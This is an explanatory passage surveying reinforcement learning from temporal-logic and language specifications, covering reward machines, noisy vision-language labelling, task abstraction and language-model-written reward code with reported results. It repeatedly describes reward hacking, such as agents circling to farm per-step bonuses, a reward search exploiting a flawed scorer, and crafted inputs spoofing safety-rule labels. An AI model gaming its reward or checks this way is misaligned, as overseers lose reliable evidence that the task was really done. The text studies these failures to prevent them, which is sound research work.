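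For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network on the same recordings to predict each task's reward without using propositions. Agents trained on its predictions scored zero or below on every task. On the robot tasks, the network predicted high rewards for behaviour that earned almost nothing under the true labels, which is reward hacking. Propositions are easier to learn from limited data because even a run that fails the task contains many examples of "drawer open" and "drawer closed".

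The labels came from a hand-written function, which the classifier is meant to replace. On a physical robot, people would have to label the recordings, and the study didn't measure how much work that would take or how many mistakes they would make. Li and colleagues also warn that someone could craft inputs that make the classifier output false propositions, so that the agent appears to have reached a subgoal or obeyed a safety rule when it hasn't.

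### Tracking a belief over machine states

Software that treats every label as correct always puts the machine in one state, and a single wrong label affects every later step. Software that allows for wrong labels instead keeps a probability distribution over the machine's states, called a belief. With a belief of 70% start and 30% carrying, the parcel robot could learn to check its gripper before setting off for the desk.

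Li and colleagues (2024) show that relying on a belief can also lead to serious errors. In their example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. The robot assigns a 60% probability of gold to one square that contains pyrite. A simple program that rounds this up to "gold" would count digging there as a success.

The digs all share the same error, so updating the belief with the 60% figure after each one wrongly treats every dig as new evidence. The belief that the robot has gold would rise from 60% after one dig to 84% (1 − 0.4²) after two and 99% after five, even though the robot has learned nothing new about the square.

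Li and colleagues instead propose a model that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history of observations, so it can learn that digging twice in one place adds nothing. It is the only one of the three methods they find to be sound when the agent can't observe the full state of the environment. In their set-up, the agent receives the true rewards during training and lacks correct labels only when acting. Detection errors can therefore make the agent act badly but can't cause it to be rewarded for the wrong thing. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by contrast, the predicted labels also determine the reward.

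Parac and colleagues use beliefs to learn the reward machine itself from noisy runs, and their agents do about as well as those with hand-written machines. The method assumes the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, so someone with reliable knowledge of the outcome has to supply that information.

### Asking a vision-language model about each image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so a designer can ask it "Is the drawer open?" without training a classifier first. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) build a complete system around this idea in *RM-VLM*, using the open model Gemma-4-31B both to write the reward machines and to label the images.

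The model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one shared list of propositions. For each task, it then writes a small machine for each independent subgoal, and software combines these into one. Parac, Ardon and colleagues generated machines ten times for each of 12 tasks. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. All 120 were equivalent when the model started from the expert's propositions. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three robot tasks whose subgoals could be done in several orders.

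Next, the model answers a question about each proposition for the recorded images. Querying it at every training step would be too slow, so the researchers train a small network to imitate its answers. The model's answers were 99.6% accurate in a grid world but only 85.7% accurate for a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. For the robot arm, accuracy was 99% on whether the cube was in the drawer, 75% on whether the drawer was open and 59% on whether the window was fully open. The window was open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate.

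#### From labels to a belief

To allow for these mistakes, the software updates a belief after each image. The new probability of machine state u′ is proportional to

Σᵤ b(u) Σ_L P(L | u) · [δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(report | L)

Here b(u) is the old probability of state u, and L runs over the labels that could be true. P(L | u) is the probability of label L when the machine is in state u. The bracket is 1 if that label moves the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the probability of getting the actual report if L were true, which comes from the labeller's error rates.

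P(L | u) can rule out impossible reports. In the grid world, every object has a colour and a shape. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and the labeller detects 90% of true propositions and reports 5% of false ones. If it reports "red" but no shape, the belief that the agent is still looking for a red object stays at 94%. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has reached one rises to 84%. Similarly, a false report of an open drawer can't complete a task if the machine requires the drawer to be unlocked first.

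The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far. For the parcel machine, which gives 1 on delivery, this expected total equals the probability of the "delivered" state. If one image raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.7 and the next lowers it to 0.2, the rewards are 0.6 and −0.5. A false detection therefore brings little lasting reward if later images contradict it, but it still earns reward if it persists from every angle. When the belief is certain, the rule gives the ordinary machine reward. The software also adds shaping rewards for progress through the machine.

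#### Results

Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained policies on fixed recordings, such as a million steps of the robot arm, and compared their system with two methods that apply the same vision-language model to the whole instruction. One uses the model to check whether the task is complete, and the other uses it to estimate the agent's progress. The table gives average success rates over five training runs for six of the 12 tasks. MiniWorld is a 3D room seen from the agent's viewpoint.

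| Task | Whole task: complete? | Whole task: progress | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: visit six objects under ordering rules | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Robot: open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
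| Robot: close the drawer and window and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| MiniWorld: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

RM-VLM beat both whole-task methods on all 12 tasks. The last column separates labelling errors from other problems. In MiniWorld, perfect labels would have raised the success rate only from 0.56 to 0.58, so most of the failures had another cause.

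Closing and locking the drawer and window is the exception. It is the only task that requires the system to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which the model labels least reliably, and perfect labels would have raised the success rate from 0.53 to 0.97. The learning algorithm also matters, since a different one reached 0.92 on this task with the same imperfect rewards, although it did worse on both cube tasks. The tasks that involve opening the window lost nothing to labelling errors, so a designer can't predict how much these errors will lower the success rate from a proposition's accuracy alone.

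Treating every label as correct gave a success rate of 0.16 on the closing and locking task, compared with 0.53 for the belief. Part of this gain may come from the machines, since the belief method used versions with extra states such as "unlocked". A test in the grid world used the same machine for both. The researchers flipped each label with a fixed probability while the agent had to visit all six objects in the right order:

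| Labels flipped | Runs with a wrong machine state if every label counts as correct | Success, labels taken as correct | Success, belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

These flips were independent, so the belief method modeled the noise correctly. Errors that repeat whenever the camera has the same view would be harder to correct.

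Parac, Ardon and colleagues did not test the whole process from sentence to trained policy. The policies in these experiments used propositions, machines and values of P(L | u) written by experts, and the generated versions of these inputs were evaluated separately. They also chose the best version of each policy by measuring its true success during training, which requires a reliable test of success.

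The system still needs some labelled data, because the error rates used in the belief update are estimated by comparing the model's answers with correct labels on recorded runs. Rough estimates may be enough when errors are rare. With 2% of labels flipped, assuming twice the true error rate lowered the success rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. With 5% flipped, doubling the assumed rate lowered it from 0.52 to zero, because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

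## Dividing the task into subgoals and leaving out irrelevant detail

Long tasks take many samples to learn, even with perfect labels. Jothimurugan and colleagues observe that the number of samples needed grows rapidly with the size of the specification, partly because most methods train a single neural network for the whole task. A task abstraction can reduce this number by dividing the task into short stages or removing irrelevant state variables.

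### Writing the task in stages

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced SPECTRL, a language built for dividing tasks into stages. It has four constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| achieve b | Reach a state where b holds |
| φ ensuring b | Carry out φ with b true at every step |
| φ₁; φ₂ | Carry out φ₁, then φ₂ |
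| φ₁ or φ₂ | Carry out either one |

In SPECTRL, the parcel instruction becomes "(achieve parcel; achieve desk) ensuring outside-lab". It can't express everything that LTL can. For example, SPECTRL has no construct for repeating a task forever or for responding whenever some event occurs.

Software compiles the specification into a task monitor, which resembles a reward machine but also stores numbers, such as the smallest distance from the lab so far. The monitor gives each whole run one score. A completed run gets its robustness score. An unfinished run gets a score based on how many stages it completed and how close it came to finishing the next one. The software spaces these scores so that a run that gets further always ranks higher.

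Suppose a task has two stages, collecting a parcel and delivering it, and closeness to the next stage ranges from −10 (far away) to 0 (almost there). A run that never collects the parcel scores between −50 and −40, one that collects it but doesn't deliver it scores between −30 and −20, and one that delivers it scores between 0 and 1.

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani prove that this keeps the best policy unchanged in deterministic environments. The best policy can change when the environment involves chance. With these numbers, a policy that delivers the parcel half the time and otherwise gets stuck far from the mail room averages about −25. A policy that always collects the parcel but stops just short of the desk scores higher, averaging about −20, even though it never delivers the parcel.

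The shaping worked well in experiments despite some randomness. The seven tasks used a simulated robot moving in a plane, and the longest was to visit five places in order while avoiding an obstacle. SPECTRL learned policies with a success rate of at least 97% on every task, although on the two longest tasks one training run in five fell short. Two earlier methods that used a single network without memory did poorly on the three longest tasks, where the right move depends on which places the robot has already visited.

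### One short policy per edge

SPECTRL still trains on the whole task at once. DiRL, the system in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), divides the training as well by turning a SPECTRL specification into a graph. Each vertex is a subgoal region, the set of states in which a subgoal counts as reached, and each edge is the short task of getting from one region to the next without breaking a safety rule. The graph has at most one more vertex than the specification has operators.

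DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and looks for the best route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths:

1. Starting from the initial vertex, train a policy for every edge that leaves it.
2. Run each policy many times to estimate its success probability p, and set the cost of the edge to −log p.
3. Move to the unvisited vertex with the lowest total cost, and record the states in which the agent actually arrives there.
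4. Train policies for the edges leaving that vertex, starting from those states.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the nearest vertex is a final one.

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a route into a sum, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. Suppose the robot already holds the parcel and can either go straight to the desk through a crowded hall or go to the lift and then the desk.

| Route | Success on each edge | Total cost | Success on the whole route |
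|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.70 |
| By the lift | 0.9, then 0.9 | 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.211 | 0.81 |

DiRL chooses the lift, although that route has more steps that can go wrong. If the hall policy had succeeded 95% of the time, its cost would have been 0.051, and the algorithm would have finished at the desk without training the policy from the lift to the desk.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chosen route satisfies the specification with at least the probability calculated from its edges. Choosing by success probability also helps with the discounting problem of the hatch and the walk. If the specification lists them as separate options, DiRL compares their success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and picks the walk, whatever discount factor it used to train each policy. If a shaped reward produces a bad policy for one edge, the problem shows up in that edge's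 measured success rate.

DiRL's search isn't guaranteed to find the best route, because the cost of an edge depends on how the agent reached the region where that edge starts. DiRL also follows the same route from every state in a region, even if another route would be better from some of them. And it needs a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has visited, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

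#### How many samples it needs

The main test was a building with 16 rooms. In each segment of the task, the agent had to reach the diagonally opposite room through one of two corner rooms. With all doors open, DiRL learned good policies for up to four segments, or 16 edges. None of the competing methods, including Toro Icarte and colleagues' QRM with counterfactual updates, got past one segment. The number of environment steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, since each edge takes about the same effort to learn.

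Each edge still took many training steps. In a smaller building with nine rooms, the researchers tried between 3,000 and 30,000 episodes of 20 steps for each edge, or 60,000 to 600,000 steps. A simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target used 1,000 to 4,000 episodes of 40 steps per edge, or 160,000 to 640,000 steps across the task's four edges. DiRL learned this task quickly, while the other methods were ineffective.

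Some of that advantage came from the person who wrote the subgoals. For the robot arm, "near the block" meant that the gripper was wide open, lined up with the block and slightly above it. This definition contains much of what a learner would otherwise have to discover about grasping. A designer who doesn't know how to do the task can't supply such subgoals, and the sample counts don't show how many samples DiRL would need with a vaguer specification.

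#### Using the automaton as a rough map

*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) trains a single policy on the product MDP and uses the automaton to guide exploration. The method estimates how likely the agent is to move from one automaton state to another, calculates the value of each automaton state from these estimates, and uses the values as potentials for reward shaping. At first, the method optimistically assumes that the agent can reach any neighbouring automaton state in one step.

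Suppose every possible move in the parcel automaton is equally likely at first. From the carrying state, the robot is then as likely to deliver as to fail, so carrying has half the value of delivered. Likewise, start has a quarter of that value. As training data accumulate, the method replaces these initial probabilities with observed frequencies. Camacho and colleagues' potentials, in contrast, stay fixed even if a transition turns out to be almost impossible in the actual building.

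### Policies that accept new formulas

DiRL has to train again when the specification contains an edge it hasn't learned. A formula-conditioned policy takes the formula as an input alongside the observation, so a user can give it a new task without further training. (ARM-FM's policy similarly receives a sentence describing the current machine state.)

Kuo and colleagues trained such a policy in 2020, using a neural network that remembers past observations. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, removed the need for that memory. At every step, their software rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done, a procedure called progression. The rule for "until" is

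prog(p U q) = prog(q) ∨ (prog(p) ∧ (p U q))

where prog(p) is "true" or "false" if p is a simple proposition, depending on the current label. For the parcel formula, the results match the states of the automaton: ¬lab U desk while the robot is carrying the parcel, "true" after delivery and "false" after entering the lab too early. The agent earns 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". A neural network that follows the formula's tree structure converts the remaining formula into numbers for the policy.

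Each training episode used a new random formula. In LetterWorld, a grid of 49 squares with 12 letters scattered over it, one family of tasks contained more than 5 × 10³⁹ formulas, so nearly every test formula was new. Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested formulas larger than any in training. In training, agents had to visit letters in up to four sequences, each with up to five letters. In testing, they completed 98% of tasks with sequences of up to 15 letters and 99% of tasks with up to 12 sequences. An agent that received the original formula without progression completed 3% and 54% of these tasks, respectively.

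Rules about what to avoid were harder for the agents. When the researchers raised the number of sequences to avoid from two to three, the average reward fell from 0.97 to 0.64. Since the penalty for a violation is 1, this average means that the agents broke a rule in up to 18% of runs.

#### Looking beyond the next subgoal

Progression gives the policy the whole remaining task, which it may need even to choose its first move. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rooms, one containing a parcel and a hammer, the other a parcel and a wrench. The agent enters a room by a one-way conveyor belt. The task is either "parcel, then hammer" or "parcel, then wrench", with equal probability. An agent that receives only the first subgoal, "parcel", has to guess which room to enter,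 so it can't succeed more than 50% of the time.

DiRL's edge policies have the same weakness, because each is rewarded only for reaching the next region. A designer can avoid the problem by listing "parcel in the hammer room" and "parcel in the wrench room" as separate subgoals, but must first notice that it matters which room the parcel is in.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) also plans over the whole task. It trains a policy on random sequences of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. Given a formula, it builds the corresponding automaton, lists the paths that would satisfy the formula, and turns each path into such a sequence. The policy then follows the sequence that the trained value function rates highest.

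After 15 million training steps in each of three environments, DeepLTL's success rates on 16 complex formulas not used in training ranged from 86% to 100%, while LTL2Action's ranged from 7% to 100%. DeepLTL can also handle endless tasks such as patrols, which LTL2Action can't. Jackermeier and Abate train it with ordinary discounting to get faster solutions, accepting that this may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula.

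Listing every path becomes impractical for large automata, so Abate and colleagues build automaton states only when the agent reaches them. Each state contains the formula that remains to be satisfied, plus a second formula if part of the task must recur forever. The policy receives two kinds of features that describe these formulas.

The first kind of feature, trueness, roughly measures how easily a formula can be satisfied. For "eventually red, and from some point on always yellow", the software treats the two parts as independent yes-or-no statements. Only one of the four combinations makes both true, so the trueness is 0.25. Visiting red satisfies the first part and raises trueness to 0.5, which marks red as a useful next step. The second kind of feature indicates which propositions will matter after that step. Without it, the agent in the conveyor-belt example succeeded only half the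 time.

The table gives average success rates on finite tasks. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives between coloured zones. "Changing rules" means the things to avoid differ from stage to stage, and "one fixed rule" means they stay the same.

| Tasks | States in the full automaton | States actually built | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | Semantic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small | 9 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
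| LetterWorld, changing rules | 233 | 5 | 0.57 | No action in 10 minutes | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, one fixed rule | 1,072 | 7 | 0.12 | No action in 10 minutes | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, changing rules | 83 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, one fixed rule | 1,162 | 7 | 0.39 | No action in 10 minutes | 0.79 |

DeepLTL performs at least as well as the new method when it can finish its search, but the new method works on much larger formulas. However, a success rate of 0.79 may be too low for a task with a safety rule, and it doesn't distinguish violations from runs that ran out of time.

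Only the formulas were new in these experiments; the propositions were the same as in training, and the layouts were random arrangements of familiar objects. A user could ask the parcel robot to visit the desk before the mail room, but a rule about the stairs would generally need more training if "stairs" wasn't in the robot's vocabulary. All three methods also assume error-free labels.

### When two states can be merged

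The other kind of abstraction removes detail from each state and keeps the stages unchanged. If the parcel robot's office has 100 squares, eight possible carpet colours and a floor that may be wet or dry, and the reward machine has four states, there are 6,400 combinations. Ignoring the carpet colour leaves 800.

Removing a variable merges all the states that differ only in that variable. The merger is safe if any two merged states s₁ and s₂ satisfy two conditions for every action a:

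R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summed over the states s′ in each merged group

Both states must give the same reward and the same chance of moving to each merged group. The merged states then form an MDP of their own, and its best policy is also best in the original environment. Researchers call such states bisimilar. If a reward machine supplies the reward, the comparison has to use product states so that the abstraction never merges "carrying" with "start".

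The carpet colour passes this test, but floor wetness fails it if the robot slips more often on a wet floor. The reward for delivery is the same on wet and dry floors, but the same action has different probabilities of taking the robot to each place. A variable can therefore be essential for reaching the goal even if it isn't part of the goal.

Checking the condition exactly requires the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. In practice, somebody has to judge which variables matter.

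### Letting a language model choose the features

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, give this job to a language model. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), has three steps:

1. Software converts the camera image into a list of objects with their colours or textures.
2. GPT-4 reads the instruction and answers, for each type of object and each colour, whether it is relevant.
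3. Software produces a new image in which the relevant objects are white and everything else is black.

The policy receives only this black-and-white image. For "something to drink water out of", GPT-4 has to recognize that a bowl or a pan would work but a letter block would not. For "sweep the block without touching the pan", it has to keep both the block and the pan in the image.

Peng and colleagues used imitation learning, in which the policy copies demonstrations instead of maximising a reward. They tested it on 13 tasks on a simulated tabletop with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, training on 10 to 50 demonstrations per task. Policies with selected features outperformed policies that learned from the full image and the instruction at every number of demonstrations. They plotted these results as curves but did not report how many demonstrations the method saves.

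It also compared GPT-4 with 18 people who chose the features by hand. The resulting policies performed about equally well, but people needed significantly less time when they only had to correct GPT-4's list. The researchers also tested changing the colours of relevant objects or adding a distracting one. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations performed better under these changes if they used the selected features.

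These results come from favourable conditions, in which the simulator supplied perfect outlines and descriptions of every object and a program provided the demonstrations. On a physical Spot robot, which learned to fetch fruit and throw away a drink from one demonstration each, the method usually worked. Most of its failures occurred because the image-captioning software couldn't describe an object that it had detected, so the language model couldn't select that object from the list of features.

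People may also disagree about what is relevant, so *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends language-guided abstraction to take the user's preferences into account.

### When the abstraction drops something that matters

A language model that chooses features based on the instruction may miss relevant ones, because people leave out what they take for granted. For example, someone asking for a parcel probably won't mention the floor. LGA's black-and-white image might then show the parcel and the desk, but not whether the floor between them is wet.

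Suppose the floor is wet on one run in five. The corridor route succeeds 99% of the time when the floor is dry and 50% when it is wet, and a longer route through the lobby succeeds 90% of the time in either case.

| What the policy observes | What it learns to do | Success in use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the floor is wet | Corridor when dry, lobby when wet | 97.2% |
| Nothing about the floor | Always lobby | 90.0% |
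| Nothing about the floor, after training only on dry days | Always corridor | 89.2% |

Without the floor variable, the policy has to choose the same route on wet and dry days, so neither more training nor a better reward can raise success above 90%. Including an unnecessary variable is a much smaller problem, since it slows learning but still lets the agent find the best policy.

If training includes wet days, the mistake makes the learning curve level off too low. The designer may not know what level to expect, so a more direct check is to look for cases where the same abstract state and action have very different outcomes. Some of this variation is chance, but if taking the corridor fails 50% of the time on wet days and 1% on dry ones, the abstraction should have kept the floor's condition. The designer must keep the original recordings to run this check, because the abstract states no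 longer include that variable.

If all the training days were dry, the policy would succeed 99% of the time in training, and no check on those data would find anything wrong. Only a test that deliberately varies the removed features would reveal the problem. Peng and colleagues' tests with new colours and distracting objects check that the policy ignores harmless changes, so they would not reveal it.

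A designer can also give the policy the original image along with the abstract one. Peng and colleagues tried this, and the resulting policies were still more robust to changed scenes than those trained without selected features. With both images, the policy can at least learn about the wet floor if it appears in the training data. But the learner again has to deal with all the detail that the abstraction was meant to remove.

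## Having a language model write the reward as code

A designer can also skip the formula and ask a language model to write the reward as a short program that reads the simulator's variables and returns a number at every step. For the parcel robot, the model might write the same small bonuses for progress that a person would. But without a formula to compare the program with, the designer has to judge it mainly by the behaviour it produces, which requires training a policy on it first.

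### The reward design problem

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, state the task as an optimisation problem. Given an instruction I and an environment E, find the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I)

L is the learning algorithm, so L(E, R) is the policy it produces when it trains on R. S scores how well that policy's behaviour matches the instruction.

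Under this definition, a reward's quality depends on the behaviour that a particular learner learns from it. The sparse delivery reward, for example, scores badly if the robot never happens to make a delivery. When Lee and colleagues trained agents on sparse rewards for 12 tabletop tasks, the agents succeeded only 17% of the time.

The definition also shifts much of the difficulty to designing S. A search that tries dozens of rewards and keeps the one with the highest score can exploit flaws in S, just as training can exploit flaws in a reward. If S checks only whether the parcel ends up at the desk, the search can select a reward that teaches the robot to throw it there.

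### Eureka and its predecessors

Three systems from 2023 established the approach. Yu and colleagues' Language to Rewards turned descriptions of robot motions into reward code, which a separate controller used to choose actions. Xie and colleagues' Text2Reward wrote Python rewards from a task description and a compact summary of the environment, and it could revise them after a person commented on the robot's behaviour. Ma and colleagues' Eureka took the person out of the loop and searched over many rewards:

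1. A language model reads the environment's source code and the task description, then writes a batch of reward functions, usually 16.
2. Software trains a policy on each one.
3. A measure of task performance ranks the policies, and the software keeps the best reward function.
4. The language model receives that function and a summary of how each of its parts changed during training. It then writes the next batch.

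After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues reported that its rewards beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks.

The third step still depends on a person. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that the user has to supply the performance measure, so Eureka can improve a reward but can't determine what good performance is. Forward speed is an easy choice for a running robot, but a measure for "carry the parcel carefully" may be nearly as hard to write as the reward.

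In Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, the language model also writes the measures. It writes three evaluation programs from a plain-language description of the robot and its task, and in each round the system selects the reward function that most of these programs rank first. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. LEARN-Opt's best reward was better than Eureka's on three tasks and slightly worse on two. But on every task, the average run of either system produced a worse reward than the simulator's default.

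Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a designer should run such a system several times and keep the best result. But they used their own hand-written measures to pick the best of the ten results, so a designer without a measure would not know which reward to keep.

### Watching what the robot does

Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, and very different failures can produce similar numbers. Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), also looks at images of the trained robot. GPT-5, which accepts both text and images, does all the writing and analysis:

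1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code and divides the task into subtasks, usually five to ten.
2. It writes several reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, with a large bonus for success.
3. Software trains a policy on each reward function and records three runs of each policy.
4. GPT-5 examines images from each run alongside the logged reward values. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
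5. The software keeps the reward function with the highest average score. GPT-5 can reword the subtask that contributed most to unintended behaviour, and then writes new reward functions to correct the failures it found.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for five rounds. RDA uses the scores from step 4 to choose which reward to keep, so it doesn't need a separate performance measure for that choice. But a person has still defined success, because the code that GPT-5 reads includes the benchmark's success condition.

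Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm from the ManiSkill collection and on four longer tasks for a simulated humanoid from HumanoidBench. They measured the success rate, which is the share of runs that end in the right state according to the benchmark's own check. They also measured an alignment rate, for which GPT-4.1 rated how well five videos of each policy matched the instruction, scoring each video four times from 1 to 5. They converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

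| Who or what wrote the reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka did nearly as well as RDA on the short tabletop tasks, although only RDA learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies reached the goal slightly more often than RDA's but followed the instructions much less closely.

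#### The package task

In one humanoid task, the robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, "maintain contact" and push it to a target. Within the first two rounds, RDA's policy succeeded every time, so a designer who looked only at success rates would have stopped there. But its alignment was only 0.30. The humanoid was leaning its torso against the package and shoving it along. Eureka's humanoid threw the package and had an alignment of 0.28.

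GPT-5 reported that the humanoid's hands made only weak and uneven contact. It reworded the subtask to require both palms on the back of the package, and it changed the code to make the reward for forward motion proportional to the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the reward is multiplied by 0.1 rather than by the average of 0.5, so pushing with one hand earns little. After more rounds like this, alignment reached 0.68.

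The instruction doesn't mention hands. GPT-5 added them when it divided the task into subtasks, and then treated leaning as a fault. Most people would probably agree with that reading, but a user who wanted only steady contact would get a requirement they never stated. The list of subtasks is much shorter than the code, so a user can easily read it before training and remove such additions.

#### How far to trust the alignment scores

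GPT-4.1 did all the grading, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings. To reduce bias, they used a different model from the one that designed the rewards. But RDA keeps the rewards whose results look right to one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then grades those results. Eureka didn't select rewards by how their results looked, which could account for part of its lower alignment. The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

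An experiment on the package and charger tasks supports the idea that the improvement comes from looking at the robot. Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Starting each round from the best policy so far raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of recorded runs raised it to 0.82. Adding subtasks raised it to 0.84 and increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

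Rewards for separate subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket.

### Reward flooding

A more general risk of partial rewards is that small rewards at every step can add up to more than the reward for finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem, reward flooding, as one of the two most common mistakes that language models make when they write rewards for MiniGrid, the collection of grid worlds that includes DoorKey.

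Suppose the parcel robot gets 0.2 per step for carrying the parcel and 1 for delivering it, and delivery ends the episode. The robot earns 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3 if it carries the parcel for ten steps and delivers it, but 20 if it stands in the corridor holding the parcel for 100 steps. The best policy is never to deliver, even though each line of the reward looks sensible.

Even with discounting, an agent can earn more by collecting a bonus forever than by finishing the task, unless the bonus is tiny. A bonus of b at every step, forever, is worth b/(1 − γ). Finishing at once for a reward of 1 is better only if b is less than 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, also with γ = 0.99, the language model's reward code gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward in DoorKey. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

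The same arithmetic applies to more elaborate rewards. One function GPT-5 wrote for the package task gives up to 1.1 per step in partial rewards and a bonus of 8 for success. With Lee and colleagues' discount factor of 0.98, a humanoid that receives a steady 0.3 per step gets a return of 15. In a run they describe from that task, the humanoid pushed the package almost to the target, then stayed pressed against it until time ran out without registering a success. If success ends the episode, flooding could explain this.

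Giving a bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but the bonus can still change which policy is best. Suppose the parcel robot gets 0.2 for its first pick-up and 1 for delivery, without discounting. On one route it always gets the parcel but delivers it only 50% of the time, for an average return of 0.70. On another it gets the parcel 55% of the time and always delivers it after pick-up, for an average of 0.66. Maximizing the average return therefore selects the first route, although it produces fewer deliveries. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues' system, like most of its kind, doesn't require the language model to use it.

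The other common mistake was misreading the simulator's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for "turn left" and 2 for "move forward". Some generated rewards gave these numbers the wrong meanings, and others used variables that the documentation didn't list. Wang and colleagues found no such errors in the final programs once they gave the models a complete description of the interface, so this mistake is much easier to prevent than flooding.

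### Testing whether revision helps

Wang and colleagues built a system that checks for these mistakes during trial runs of 500 episodes. If the agent earns a high reward but rarely succeeds, the system warns the language model about possible reward hacking. If both the reward and the success rate are low, it warns that the bonuses may be too small. The language model can revise its reward code up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

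In one series of revisions on DoorKey, the first reward gave the agent 0.01 for each step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. The language model removed this bonus, tried rewards for exploring new parts of the grid, and ended with one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still. After full training with the final version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

Over ten such series with Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate on DoorKey averaged 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for rewards the model wrote in a single attempt and 2.3% for the sparse reward alone. On KeyCorridor, a harder task, the figures were 86.7%, 31.2% and 11.7%. A reward that people had written and tuned reached 100% on DoorKey but only 29.2% on KeyCorridor. On two other tasks, both kinds of generated reward did worse than the sparse reward.

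Longer training doesn't explain the gain. With as many episodes as the revised rewards had used in total, agents with only the sparse reward still succeeded just 4.7% of the time on DoorKey. But the prompts also differed, because the revision prompt included a list of common mistakes that the single-attempt prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues tested how much this list contributed:

| What the model received when revising | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
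|---|---|---|
| Results of the trial run | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and a warning about the fault detected | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came from the fixed list, which takes no extra work to add to the first prompt. The warnings may help further, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure.

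In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the model the list and the full interface description from the start, then compared its first reward with the revised version. They did ten pairs of runs for each combination of three models and two tasks.

| Model | Task | First reward | Revised reward | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% | −5.5 to 43.8 |
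| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% | −0.3 to 26.7 |
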